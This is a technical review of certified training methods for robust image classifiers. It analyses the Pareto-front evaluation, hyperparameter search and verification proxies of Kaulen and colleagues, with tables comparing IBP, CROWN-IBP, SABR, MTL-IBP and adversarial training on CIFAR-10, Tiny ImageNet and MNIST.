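Hypervolume condenses a front into one number. With two metrics it is an area. Each configuration covers the rectangle between a fixed reference point and its own pair of accuracies, and the hypervolume is the area of all these rectangles together, counting overlaps once. Measured from (0, 0), the areas are:

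- SABR: 81.96 × 64.11 + 80.15 × (64.44 − 64.11) ≈ 5,281
- MTL-IBP: 79.95 × 63.99 + 79.87 × (64.54 − 63.99) ≈ 5,160

SABR's area is 2.3% larger. It is hard to say whether that is a lot, because the two regions have 5,152 units in common, nearly all of either total. Most of this shared area stands for results that nobody would want, such as 30% natural and 20% certified accuracy. Moving the reference point closer removes much of it and changes the comparison:

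| Reference point (natural, certified) | SABR | MTL-IBP | SABR's area compared with MTL-IBP's |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5,281 | 5,160 | 2.3% larger |
| (60, 40) | 536 | 490 | 9.5% larger |
| (79, 63) | 3.67 | 1.42 | 158% larger |
| (79, 64.3) | 0.16 | 0.21 | 23% smaller |

The order reverses in the last row because only B and D reach 64.3% certified accuracy, and D does better than B on that metric.

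The reference point also determines how much weight each accuracy gets. For a single network at 80% natural and 64% certified accuracy, with area measured from (0, 0), one more certified point adds 80 units and one more natural point adds 64, so a certified point is worth 1.25 natural points. Measured from (60, 40), a certified point adds 20 units and a natural point adds 24, so a certified point is worth only 0.83 natural points. Hypervolume therefore depends on a judgement about which accuracy matters more, as a sum of the two does, but the judgement is harder to see.

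### Searching over all hyperparameters

The protocol of Kaulen and colleagues begins with a search space of hyperparameters. Ten are common to all methods, including the learning rate, the choice of optimiser, the L1 strength, the lengths of the early training phases and a factor that enlarges the training radius. Each method adds its own. SABR and MTL-IBP add four: the trade-off parameter and the attack's number of steps, step size and radius. This gives 14 hyperparameters to tune together. Even a grid with three values for each would have almost 4.8 million combinations, so the search can test only a selection of them.

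The program chooses configurations by Bayesian optimisation. Each run starts by training a network with each of ten random configurations and measuring its natural and certified accuracy. The program then fits a Gaussian process to each accuracy. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts the result of an untried configuration and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The uncertainty is small near configurations already tried and large far from them. The program uses these models, known as surrogates, to decide what to try next because they take much less compute than training a network.

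The program picks the configuration with the highest expected hypervolume improvement, which is the area it would add to the current front, averaged over the outcomes the surrogates predict. Suppose the front consists of A and B, and an untried configuration has an even chance of turning out like C or D. C would add nothing, and D would add a strip 0.10 high and 79.87 wide, or about 8 units measured from (0, 0), so the expected improvement is about 4. Real surrogates predict a continuous range of outcomes, but the principle is the same. The program trains the chosen configuration, updates the surrogates with the result and repeats this until it has used 100 trials.

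Kaulen and colleagues set minimum natural and certified accuracies to keep the search away from extremes such as adversarial training. A configuration that falls below either minimum adds no area.

| Setting | Minimum natural accuracy (%) | Minimum certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 60 | 40 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 40 | 25 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 20 | 15 |

Complete verification of every trial would take far too long, so as a proxy for certified accuracy, the search uses the share of images that IBP, CROWN-IBP or CROWN can certify. It runs these incomplete verifiers in order of increasing computation, passing only undecided images to the next. The minimum certified accuracy also applies to the proxy, so a network could fail the 40% minimum even though a complete verifier would certify 60% of images.

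Kaulen and colleagues run the search three times with different random seeds, in case one run gets stuck in a poor region, and merge the three fronts. This gives each method 300 trials per setting, compared with up to 250 in CTBENCH.

A merged front can contain configurations with almost identical results, so if it has more than five configurations, the protocol groups them by single-linkage clustering. Each configuration starts as its own cluster, and two clusters merge whenever a member of one lies within 0.05 of a member of the other. The unit is apparently percentage points, since the published fronts keep configurations only about 0.2 points apart. The protocol then runs the complete verifier αβ-CROWN on one randomly chosen configuration from each cluster, and the final front uses the resulting certified accuracies.

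Kaulen and colleagues wanted the search space to include every value used in earlier papers, but it limits λ and α to between 0.001 and 0.5, while CTBENCH's SABR network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 uses λ = 0.7. At that radius, the search selected the upper limit of 0.5 for one published SABR configuration and one MTL-IBP configuration. On Tiny ImageNet, it selected values at or near the lower limit. Because these values are at or near the limits, there may be better ones outside the range.

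The code is part of *CTRAIN*, an open-source library from RWTH Aachen University. Version 1.0.0, from October 2026, implements nine certified training methods, including all six in CTBENCH, and runs the search with a single function call. Its example for MTL-IBP uses one run of 100 trials with the minimum accuracies for 2/255, then loads the configuration with the highest certified accuracy. Kaulen's *Pareto-front models for Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* provides the 145 trained networks on the final fronts, so other researchers can measure more of their properties without repeating the search.

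### How well the proxy predicts certified accuracy

Kaulen and colleagues checked the proxy with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two metrics rank the networks identically, about 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −1 if one ranking reverses the other. The table compares certified accuracy from incomplete and complete verification, with the number of networks in brackets.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
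|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.74 (11) | 1.00 (13) | 0.62 (9) |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.85 (10) | 1.00 (8) | 0.70 (5) |
| SABR | 0.67 (11) | 0.84 (12) | 0.39 (7) |
| MTL-IBP | 0.33 (10) | 0.98 (12) | 1.00 (2) |

The average correlation is 0.76, which Kaulen and colleagues consider high. It includes a perfect score for MTL-IBP on Tiny ImageNet, but this is weak evidence because only two networks were compared, and they can only be in the same order or the opposite one. The proxy works very well at 8/255, where complete verification adds few proofs. At 2/255 it adds many, and the correlation for MTL-IBP is only 0.33. With ten networks, a value that low could occur even if there were no relationship.

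These figures cover only networks on the fronts, whose accuracies are often close together. That tends to lower a correlation, so the proxy may do better across the whole search space. A more serious problem, which Kaulen and colleagues partly acknowledge, is that they ran the complete verifier only on networks that had already done well on the proxy. They would therefore have missed any network that CROWN can barely certify but αβ-CROWN can certify easily.

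CTBENCH's MTL-IBP network for 2/255 has a certified accuracy of only 23.31% with incomplete verification up to CROWN-IBP, but 64.41% with MN-BaB. Across the six methods in that setting, these two accuracies have a rank correlation of −0.94. This comparison is stricter than the proxy's actual use requires, because Kaulen and colleagues also use the tighter CROWN bounds and compare configurations only within one method. Still, the negative correlation suggests that the search may favour networks that are easy to verify over those with the highest certified accuracy.

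The proxy can also change which method ranks higher. At 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues list full-search hypervolumes of 0.4752 for SABR and 0.4823 for MTL-IBP, with accuracies written as fractions. On the percentage scale these are 4,752 and 4,823, which are smaller than the areas covered by A and B alone and by C and D alone. A front must cover at least as much area as any two of its members, so the listed values almost certainly come from the proxy. MTL-IBP is ahead under the proxy, but SABR is ahead on the completely verified points.

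Kaulen and colleagues argue that the results justify the proxy, since the search found configurations better than any published before. This is good evidence that the proxy leads to strong networks, but it doesn't show how many stronger ones the search missed.

### Comparison with a sweep

To find out whether the full search is worth the extra computation, Kaulen and colleagues compared it with a sweep of MTL-IBP's α parameter on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 20 values of α, spaced logarithmically between 10⁻⁶ and 1, and kept all other settings as De Palma and colleagues had published them. At 8/255, the search did about as well as the sweep. At 2/255, some configurations from the search dominated those from the sweep.

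The comparison favours the search because Kaulen and colleagues saved time by scoring both fronts with CROWN, an incomplete verifier. The search had optimised certified accuracy from incomplete verifiers, whereas De Palma and colleagues had tuned their settings for a complete one. The search also used 300 trials, compared with 20 for the sweep. However, the sweep started from settings that experts had already tuned by hand, and its 20 trials do not include that work. For a well-studied method and dataset, a sweep therefore gives much of the front with a fifteenth of the training runs, but a new method has no such starting point and needs some kind of search first.

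A difference in code could also have explained the gains over earlier papers. Kaulen and colleagues tested this by retraining published configurations in CTRAIN, and found that its code gave these configurations no advantage. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, natural accuracy was 80.04% against the published 80.11%, and certified accuracy under incomplete verification was 50.09% against 51.35%. At 8/255, the certified figure was 2.3 points below the published one.

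### Fewer trials

The fronts kept improving until the end of the search, but after 50 trials per run they already covered between 92% and 99% of their final area. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that 50 trials usually give a good approximation. When computing time is limited, they advise shortening the verifier's timeout before reducing the number of trials.

These areas are measured from (0, 0), so a small percentage increase in area can mean a meaningful gain in accuracy. MTL-IBP's area at 2/255 grew by 1.45% between 50 and 75 trials. At a natural accuracy of 80%, that equals a gain of almost 0.9 points in certified accuracy along the whole front, more than the 0.80 points that separate the three best methods in CTBENCH. SABR's area on Tiny ImageNet grew by 7% over the same interval.

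The number of trials can even decide which method comes out ahead. These are the areas for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Trials per run | IBP | CROWN-IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1829 | 0.1427 | 0.1370 | 0.1522 |
| 20 | 0.1888 | 0.1811 | 0.1753 | 0.1761 |
| 50 | 0.2106 | 0.1961 | 0.1886 | 0.1990 |
| 75 | 0.2120 | 0.2063 | 0.1909 | 0.2020 |
| 100 | 0.2132 | 0.2074 | 0.1936 | 0.2026 |

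IBP ranks first throughout, while CROWN-IBP and MTL-IBP swap places three times. IBP also has the fewest settings to tune, 12 compared with 14 for SABR and MTL-IBP, so giving each method the same number of trials may favour the simpler method, especially when that number is small.

### Lucky runs and test images

The search trains each configuration only once, so the random seed can affect which configurations reach the front. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained their configurations for 2/255 with three seeds each and averaged the results, some configurations from the front dominated others. They count a difference from earlier results as significant only if it exceeds 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation they observed. This threshold is lenient, because if two single results each have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.7.

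By this standard, most of the differences among configurations A to D do not count. B dominates C by 0.20 and 0.45 points, and D is on the joint front because it leads by 0.10 points in certified accuracy. The clear difference is in natural accuracy, where A is about two points higher than the others with a similar certified accuracy.

In the main experiments, the search chose configurations by their accuracy on the test images, which adds a further bias. Kaulen and colleagues repeated the search for CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. The resulting fronts were strictly worse for all four methods at 2/255 and worse almost everywhere at 8/255. Some of that loss may come from having fewer images to train on, but they take it as a sign that published accuracies in this field are substantially too high. The example code in CTRAIN avoids the problem by tuning on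 held-out training images and using the test set only for the final network.

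## How Pareto fronts changed the ranking of methods

Kaulen and colleagues computed Pareto fronts for CNN7 in four settings: CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255, Tiny ImageNet at 1/255 and MNIST at 0.3. In all four, MTL-IBP and SABR each have configurations that the other cannot match, even though MTL-IBP had beaten SABR there on both natural and certified accuracy in the original papers and again in CTBENCH. On CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP also ranked much higher than before, and plain IBP joined the best methods at 8/255. Some of the other differences between fronts are too small to be meaningful.

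### CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255

Kaulen and colleagues picked two configurations from each front, one to compare with the method's published result and one to compare with CTBENCH. Each cell gives natural accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent.

| Method | Published | Front | CTBENCH | Front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84 / 52.85 | 71.40 / 55.54 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 76.78 / 59.86 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
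| SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 81.96 / 64.11 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 79.95 / 63.99 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 |

Kaulen and colleagues merged the four fronts and found that only SABR and MTL-IBP networks remained. They call the two methods complementary, with SABR better for natural accuracy and MTL-IBP better for certified accuracy. The evidence for SABR's advantage is good, since its front reaches 83.10% natural accuracy and MTL-IBP's stops at 81.54%. MTL-IBP's advantage is very weakly supported, because its highest certified accuracy is 64.61% and SABR's is 64.49%, a difference of 12 test images.

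CROWN-IBP changed the most. Compared with CTBENCH, the fairer baseline, it gained 8.73 points of natural accuracy and 3.83 points of certified accuracy. Its gap to the best certified accuracy of any method fell by about half, from 7.30 points to 3.67. The published comparison, which shows a rise from 71.52% natural and 53.97% certified accuracy to 76.78% and 59.86%, overstates the effect of tuning because the network and probably the verifier also differed.

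In CTBENCH, CROWN-IBP and IBP had almost the same natural accuracy and differed by about one point in certified accuracy. In the Pareto comparison, a CROWN-IBP configuration with 76.33% natural and 60.94% certified accuracy dominates the whole IBP front, which never exceeds 75.26% natural or 55.99% certified accuracy.

Part of CROWN-IBP's gain may come from turning off loss fusion. Another likely cause is a larger κ, the weight on the clean loss, which recent recipes had set to zero after the first epochs. The CROWN-IBP configuration at 76.33/60.94 still gives the clean loss more than 60% of the weight at the end of training, while CTBENCH's grid allowed at most 30%.

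Kaulen and colleagues also used fANOVA to estimate how much of the variation in predicted accuracy comes from each hyperparameter. For both IBP and CROWN-IBP, κ was among the most important hyperparameters in every setting they analysed, and they argue that researchers should not have abandoned it.

### CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255

| Method | Published | Front | CTBENCH | Front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
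| IBP | 48.94 / 34.97 | 52.59 / 35.09 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| CROWN-IBP | 46.29 / 33.38 | 55.11 / 33.77 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| SABR | 52.38 / 35.13 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
| MTL-IBP | 53.35 / 35.44 | 55.29 / 34.49 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |

The gains here are mostly in natural accuracy, and some come with lower certified accuracy. For example, SABR reaches 56.06% natural and 34.26% certified accuracy, compared with 52.71% and 35.34% in CTBENCH, so neither result dominates the other. For MTL-IBP, the search produced nothing clearly better than the CTBENCH network, which is slightly ahead of the front's closest configuration on both accuracies.

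All four methods contribute to the joint front. Kaulen and colleagues list the accuracies of 17 configurations in this setting, counting the ends and middle of each front. Ten of them remain after removing those that another one dominates:

| Natural accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 62.20 | 28.33 | IBP |
| 61.43 | 28.72 | CROWN-IBP |
| 58.82 | 32.55 | MTL-IBP |
| 56.87 | 32.83 | IBP |
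| 56.06 | 34.26 | SABR |
| 55.29 | 34.49 | MTL-IBP |
| 55.03 | 34.72 | MTL-IBP |
| 54.93 | 34.96 | SABR |
| 54.18 | 35.27 | MTL-IBP |
| 51.87 | 35.74 | MTL-IBP |

IBP and CROWN-IBP are strongest at high natural accuracy, and no other method matches them above 60%. The search may partly explain this, because it rejects any network with less than 25% certified accuracy under incomplete verifiers. SABR and MTL-IBP depend more on complete verification as their natural accuracy rises, so this rule probably excludes their networks at lower natural accuracy than it excludes IBP's.

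The comparison in the middle of the table is safer. In CTBENCH, IBP and MTL-IBP had nearly the same certified accuracy, but MTL-IBP was 5.77 points ahead in natural accuracy. On the fronts, IBP reaches 52.59/35.09 (natural/certified accuracy) and MTL-IBP reaches 54.18/35.27, which cuts the lead in natural accuracy to 1.59 points. This IBP result nearly matches SABR's published 52.38/35.13, so tuning IBP properly would have given about the same improvement at this radius as switching to SABR. SABR also improved with tuning and keeps a lead of about two points in natural accuracy at similar certified accuracy. Still, Kaulen and colleagues have good reason to say that progress at large radii has stalled.

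Besides loss fusion, the setting of β, the weight on the tighter bound, may explain CROWN-IBP's poor result in CTBENCH. According to Kaulen and colleagues, CTBENCH kept β at 1 throughout training. In their own search, the best networks at radius 8/255 ended training with β close to zero, while those at 2/255 ended with values between 0.87 and 1. Keeping β at 1 therefore works well at 2/255 but hurts performance at 8/255.

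### Tiny ImageNet at radius 1/255

| Method | Published | Front | CTBENCH | Front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 25.92 / 17.87 | 34.24 / 20.79 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 25.62 / 17.93 | 32.38 / 20.71 | 28.44 / 22.14 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 28.85 / 20.46 | 40.61 / 28.86 | 30.58 / 20.96 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| MTL-IBP | 37.56 / 26.09 | 39.80 / 30.45 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

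In the CTBENCH column, MTL-IBP looks far better than SABR on this dataset, leading by 5.39 points in natural accuracy and 6.77 in certified accuracy. The result also looks statistically solid. When Mao and colleagues trained both methods with three seeds, the average gap in certified accuracy was 6.35 points, with standard deviations of only about 0.2.

On the fronts, SABR reaches 40.61% natural and 28.86% certified accuracy, and MTL-IBP reaches 39.75% and 30.67%. MTL-IBP's lead in certified accuracy has shrunk to 1.81 points, and SABR is 0.86 points ahead in natural accuracy. Another SABR configuration reaches higher natural accuracy, with 42.10% natural and 27.42% certified. All the SABR configurations in the table's front columns have higher natural accuracy than CTBENCH's MTL-IBP network, and the one with 28.86% certified accuracy also beats it on that metric.

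The two SABR networks came from very different settings:

| Setting | SABR in CTBENCH (30.58 / 20.96) | SABR on the front (40.61 / 28.86) |
|---|---|---|
| λ, relative size of the small box | 0.4 | 0.002 |
| Training radius, relative to the test radius | 1 | 1.78 |
| Attack steps | 1 | 8 |
| Epochs over which the radius grows | 80 | 44 |
| Learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.002 |

The λ values differ so much that the box on the right is roughly 100 times narrower, even allowing for the larger training radius. Mao and colleagues' procedure only allowed them to keep SABR's published λ or raise it in steps of 0.1. For MTL-IBP, they only tried weights close to the adversarial end of the range. CTBENCH therefore compared a SABR network trained with fairly large boxes to an MTL-IBP network trained mostly on attacks. Repeating the runs with more seeds could not reveal this, because every seed used the same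 λ.

As on CIFAR-10, a small λ is not enough by itself. Two SABR configurations on the front both have λ = 0.001 and natural accuracies of about 42%, but their certified accuracies are 23.13% and 27.42%.

The original gap was suspect for a theoretical reason. SABR and MTL-IBP both use what De Palma and colleagues call expressive losses, so researchers can tune either method to be much more or much less like adversarial training. A comparison at one setting each can easily reflect the choice of settings instead of the methods themselves.

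On this dataset, the newer methods lead the older ones by more than they did in CTBENCH. The best certified accuracy on the CROWN-IBP front is 22.20%, 8.47 points below MTL-IBP's best, whereas the difference in CTBENCH was 5.59 points. In a lay summary of their paper, Kaulen and colleagues write that previous evaluations underestimated certified training methods, "especially older ones". That is true of CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10, but the largest improvement over CTBENCH in their results was for SABR, a newer method.

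### MNIST at radius 0.3

The methods perform almost equally well on MNIST. IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP all contribute to the joint front, and the configurations Kaulen and colleagues list for them range from 98.52% to 98.77% in natural accuracy and from 93.43% to 94.00% in certified accuracy. IBP, the oldest and simplest of the methods, has the highest certified accuracy, slightly above the best CTBENCH result even though the verifier's timeout was 300 seconds instead of 1,000. Kaulen and colleagues suspect that IBP-based training has reached its limit on this benchmark and ask readers to treat small reported advances with caution.

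On MNIST, the search also clearly failed for CROWN-IBP. The two listed configurations reach 97.98/93.22 and 97.94/93.25, while CTBENCH had already reached 98.48/93.90. The shorter timeout might explain a little of the certified gap but cannot affect natural accuracy. A front shows only the best configurations that a search has found, so a method can look worse than it is because its search went badly.

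### Related losses and other networks

Kaulen and colleagues also ran the search for CC-IBP and Exp-IBP, the two losses related to MTL-IBP. At 2/255, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP did about equally well, with CC-IBP better at high natural accuracy and MTL-IBP better at high certified accuracy. Exp-IBP was slightly worse. At 8/255, the three were close, though MTL-IBP dominated the other two. Similar results are unsurprising because all three losses combine the same two components. These comparisons used only incomplete verification, which can change the ranking of networks considerably at 2/255.

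Kaulen and colleagues tested an earlier finding that a wide version of CNN7, with twice as many filters per layer, is the best choice for certified training. They compared it on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with the standard CNN7, a narrow version, a five-layer network and a nine-layer one. The wide network did very well overall, but more than half of the joint front for SABR consists of standard CNN7 networks, mostly at the end with high certified accuracy. The fronts for MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP each include one five-layer network. Kaulen and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary and note that the verifier's short timeout, 300 seconds per image, may favour smaller networks.

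### Tuning on the test images

All four fronts on CIFAR-10 fell when Kaulen and colleagues tuned on held-out training images instead of the test images. By a rough estimate, selecting lucky results on the test set could account for up to about 1.4 points of that drop. On 10,000 test images, a certified accuracy of 64% has a standard error of about 0.5 points. If the errors of 300 configurations were independent, the luckiest result would be almost three standard errors, or 1.4 points, too high. But the errors are far from independent, because different networks tend to fail on the same images, so the bias from selection should be smaller.

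The rest of the drop probably comes from training on 40,000 images instead of 50,000. Retraining the selected configurations on all 50,000 images would separate the two effects.

A bias that affects all methods equally has little effect on their ranking. Each method had the same 300 trials on the same test images, so there is no obvious reason for one front to be much more inflated than another. Comparisons with the original papers are less fair, because hand tuning usually involves fewer trials and therefore fewer chances of a good result by luck. CTBENCH is the better baseline in this respect too, because its search was nearly as large and also lacked a separate validation set.

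### Lucky seeds

Because the search trained each configuration only once, the fronts favour lucky runs. Fixing the seed does not solve this because, as Kaulen and colleagues point out, GPU computations are not fully repeatable, so two runs with the same seed can differ noticeably. Training every configuration several times during the search would help, but they think it would take too much compute.

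Besides applying a threshold of 0.5 points, they argue that the networks did not see the final evaluation's test images in training. This argument is weak because the search had already used those images to choose the configurations.

The threshold is already lenient for comparing single runs, and it may also be based on too small a standard deviation. In Mao and colleagues' runs with three seeds, IBP at 2/255 had standard deviations of 0.72 points in natural accuracy and 0.68 in certified accuracy, and SABR at 8/255 had 0.62 in certified accuracy. Even if the standard deviation of a single run is 0.5 points, a cautious reader might require a gap of 1.4 points, which is two standard deviations of the difference between two runs. The table applies both thresholds to the main differences between the fronts.

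| Difference between fronts | Points | Over 0.5? | Over 1.4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255: SABR over MTL-IBP, natural accuracy at about 64% certified | 2.01 | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255: MTL-IBP over SABR, highest certified accuracy | 0.12 | no | no |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255: CROWN-IBP over IBP, highest certified accuracy | 4.95 | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255: IBP over SABR, highest natural accuracy | 3.08 | yes | yes |
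| CIFAR-10, 8/255: MTL-IBP over IBP, highest certified accuracy | 0.39 | no | no |
| Tiny ImageNet: MTL-IBP over SABR, highest certified accuracy | 1.81 | yes | yes |
| Tiny ImageNet: SABR over MTL-IBP, highest natural accuracy | 2.47 | yes | yes |
| MNIST, 0.3: IBP over MTL-IBP, highest listed certified accuracy | 0.27 | no | no |

The complementary strengths of SABR and MTL-IBP therefore hold on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, only SABR's advantage holds, and the two methods are level in certified accuracy.

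Seeds also matter for claims of a new record. At 2/255, MTL-IBP's best certified accuracy rose from 64.41% in CTBENCH to 64.61% on the front. But the CTBENCH figure came from a good run, since the average over three seeds was 64.00%. The 0.20-point increase is no evidence of a better recipe, because it compares one lucky run with the best of 300 others.

### Differences in code and training

Kaulen and colleagues retrained published configurations to rule out an advantage from CTRAIN's code, and found no substantial advantage for either MTL-IBP or the older methods. At 2/255, IBP's certified accuracy was 0.36 points higher than published and CROWN-IBP's was identical. At 8/255, all four methods had lower certified accuracy than published.

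The check has gaps. For SABR at 2/255, the retrained network had 46.29% certified accuracy against a published 62.84%, but the first figure comes from an incomplete verifier and the second from a complete one, so comparing them does not test the code. Kaulen and colleagues also left CTBENCH's configurations and Tiny ImageNet out of the check, although the largest gains over CTBENCH are on Tiny ImageNet. Differences in code seem unlikely to explain a ten-point gain in natural accuracy when λ differs by a factor of 200, but a direct test would have been better.

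The batch size, if anything, put them at a disadvantage. They trained with batches of 512 images to make full use of modern hardware, while earlier work on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet usually used 128. Their preliminary experiments showed that large batches hurt certified training.

The search space is a more serious difference, because it was wider than any earlier one. It included two optimisers besides the usual Adam, and most of the SABR and MTL-IBP configurations that Kaulen and colleagues list use one of them, RAdam. It also allowed up to five initial epochs of ordinary training, where earlier work had used at most one, and Kaulen and colleagues attribute part of MTL-IBP's improvement at 2/255 to these extra epochs. Some of the gains over the literature are thus improvements to the general training recipe and are weak evidence about any particular method. They do not bias the comparison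 between fronts, because all four methods could use them.

### Results published since

Papers still report only one configuration for each new method. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduced AD-CERT, which starts from an adversarially trained teacher network. A student network learns to give the same class probabilities on attacked images as the teacher gives on clean ones, while an IBP loss keeps the student verifiable. The paper appeared in June 2026, around the same time as the fronts, and takes most of its baselines from CTBENCH. It reports the highest certified accuracy of any ReLU network in all five standard settings.

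Its results look different next to the fronts. The table includes CC-DIST, an earlier method that also learns from a teacher.

| Setting | AD-CERT | CC-DIST | Nearby configurations on the fronts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 81.55 / 64.60 | SABR 81.96 / 64.11; MTL-IBP 79.10 / 64.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 55.13 / 35.52 | MTL-IBP 54.18 / 35.27 and 51.87 / 35.74 |
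| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06 / 28.19 | 43.78 / 27.88 | SABR 40.61 / 28.86; MTL-IBP 39.75 / 30.67 |

On Tiny ImageNet, AD-CERT no longer has the highest certified accuracy. MTL-IBP is 2.48 points ahead, and SABR beats AD-CERT on both natural and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT keeps its lead, but by 0.47 and 0.10 points, both below the threshold that Kaulen and colleagues use. CC-DIST looks better than a ranking by certified accuracy suggests, because its natural accuracy on Tiny ImageNet is higher than that of any network on the four fronts. Its certified accuracy there is also higher than that of the SABR network with 42.10% natural and 27.42% certified accuracy.

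Melis and colleagues also compared the two distillation methods directly, but this comparison has the same weakness as CTBENCH's comparison of SABR and MTL-IBP. They trained CC-DIST with the hyperparameters they had chosen for AD-CERT and with the same teacher. At 2/255, CC-DIST then reached 59.80% certified accuracy, compared with 65.20% for AD-CERT, and the abstract reports an advantage of up to 5.40 points. CC-DIST's published certified accuracy is 64.60%, so most of the difference disappears when each method has its own settings. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning of CC-DIST and its teacher could narrow the gap. They note that the most important shared settings already match the original ones, which leaves the teacher as the main difference.

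They did try eight values of α for AD-CERT on Tiny ImageNet, but drew no such curve for CC-DIST. By early December 2026, no other group seems to have published fronts for these methods or a reply to Kaulen and colleagues. Tools for computing fronts are available, since CTRAIN's standard tuning function now returns a front of natural and certified accuracy on validation images instead of a single best configuration.

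## Accuracy under attack, and what its gap to certified accuracy shows

The Pareto fronts of Kaulen and colleagues compare natural and certified accuracy but leave out adversarial accuracy, which measures how networks perform under attack and is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Including it changes some rankings. Networks with almost no certified accuracy often do best under attack, and two certified training methods from 2026 swap places depending on which metric is given priority.

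### Measuring adversarial accuracy

Besides plain PGD, evaluators use AutoAttack, a fixed suite that combines multi-step PGD with random search. An image counts as robust only if every attack in the suite fails. Evaluators can also use the attack inside a branch-and-bound verifier such as MN-BaB. With unlimited time, this attack would find a harmful perturbation whenever one exists.

A weak attack can make a vulnerable network look robust. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε:

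x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of L at x).

In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2025) trained an 18-layer network for CIFAR-10 on FGSM attacks of radius 24/255. By the third of 30 epochs, the network had high accuracy against FGSM but zero accuracy against seven-step PGD. FGSM always ends at a corner of the allowed region, and learning to resist that point doesn't protect the network elsewhere in the region.

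Mao and colleagues used AutoAttack on the adversarially trained networks in CTBENCH, and a combination of PGD and MN-BaB's attack on the certified ones. They describe AutoAttack and the combination as about equally strong, with the combination slightly stronger on certified networks. Comparisons between the two groups of networks may therefore slightly favour adversarial training.

### Images that are neither broken nor proved robust

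The gap between adversarial and certified accuracy is the share of images for which the attack failed and the verifier found no proof in time. CTBENCH's results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 divide the test images as follows, in percent:

| Method | Misclassified without attack | Broken by the attack | Undecided | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 32.51 | 11.39 | 0.11 | 55.99 |
| CROWN-IBP | 32.40 | 10.32 | 0.17 | 57.11 |
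| SABR | 22.14 | 12.30 | 1.95 | 63.61 |
| TAPS | 25.56 | 11.82 | 1.35 | 61.27 |
| STAPS | 22.95 | 10.96 | 1.88 | 64.21 |
| MTL-IBP | 21.18 | 11.13 | 3.28 | 64.41 |

IBP has a certified accuracy of 55.99% and an adversarial accuracy of 56.10%, which leaves only 11 of the 10,000 images undecided. For MTL-IBP the figures are 64.41% and 67.69%, which leaves 328 undecided. MTL-IBP is still the more robust network, because even if all 328 images were vulnerable, its true robust accuracy would be 8.31 points above the highest value possible for IBP.

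A small gap means only that the attack and the verifier agree on nearly every image. A network that labels every photograph "cat" has natural, adversarial and certified accuracies of 10% on CIFAR-10, and a gap of zero. IBP's network also has a small gap but low accuracy, misclassifying almost a third of the images before any attack. The attack breaks between 10% and 12% of images for all six methods, which differ much more in how many clean images they misclassify.

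The gap also depends on the verifier. With only the incomplete verifiers up to CROWN-IBP, the gap on the same MTL-IBP network grows from 3.28 to 44.38 points.

The gap between adversarial and certified accuracy shows how much a better attack or verifier could still change a comparison. MTL-IBP leads STAPS by 0.20 points in certified accuracy and 1.60 in adversarial accuracy, but in true robust accuracy STAPS could be ahead by up to 1.68 points, or MTL-IBP by up to 3.48. This uncertainty is mostly confined to the 2/255 setting, because no gap in CTBENCH's other four settings exceeds 0.78 points.

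### Comparison with adversarial training

For each setting, CTBENCH also includes one network adversarially trained with PGD and one with EDAC, a variant designed to make robustness generalize better to new images. The table compares them with whichever certified method has the highest adversarial accuracy. Each cell gives natural accuracy, then adversarial accuracy, in percent.

| Setting | PGD | EDAC | Best certified method |
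|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47 / 98.97 | 99.58 / 98.95 | TAPS 99.16 / 98.58 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43 / 93.83 | 99.51 / 95.02 | TAPS 98.56 / 94.66 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67 / 72.41 | 89.18 / 72.42 | MTL-IBP 78.82 / 67.69 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.71 / 35.93 | 78.95 / 42.48 | SABR 52.71 / 36.11 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78 / 33.16 | 46.79 / 33.16 | MTL-IBP 35.97 / 28.49 |

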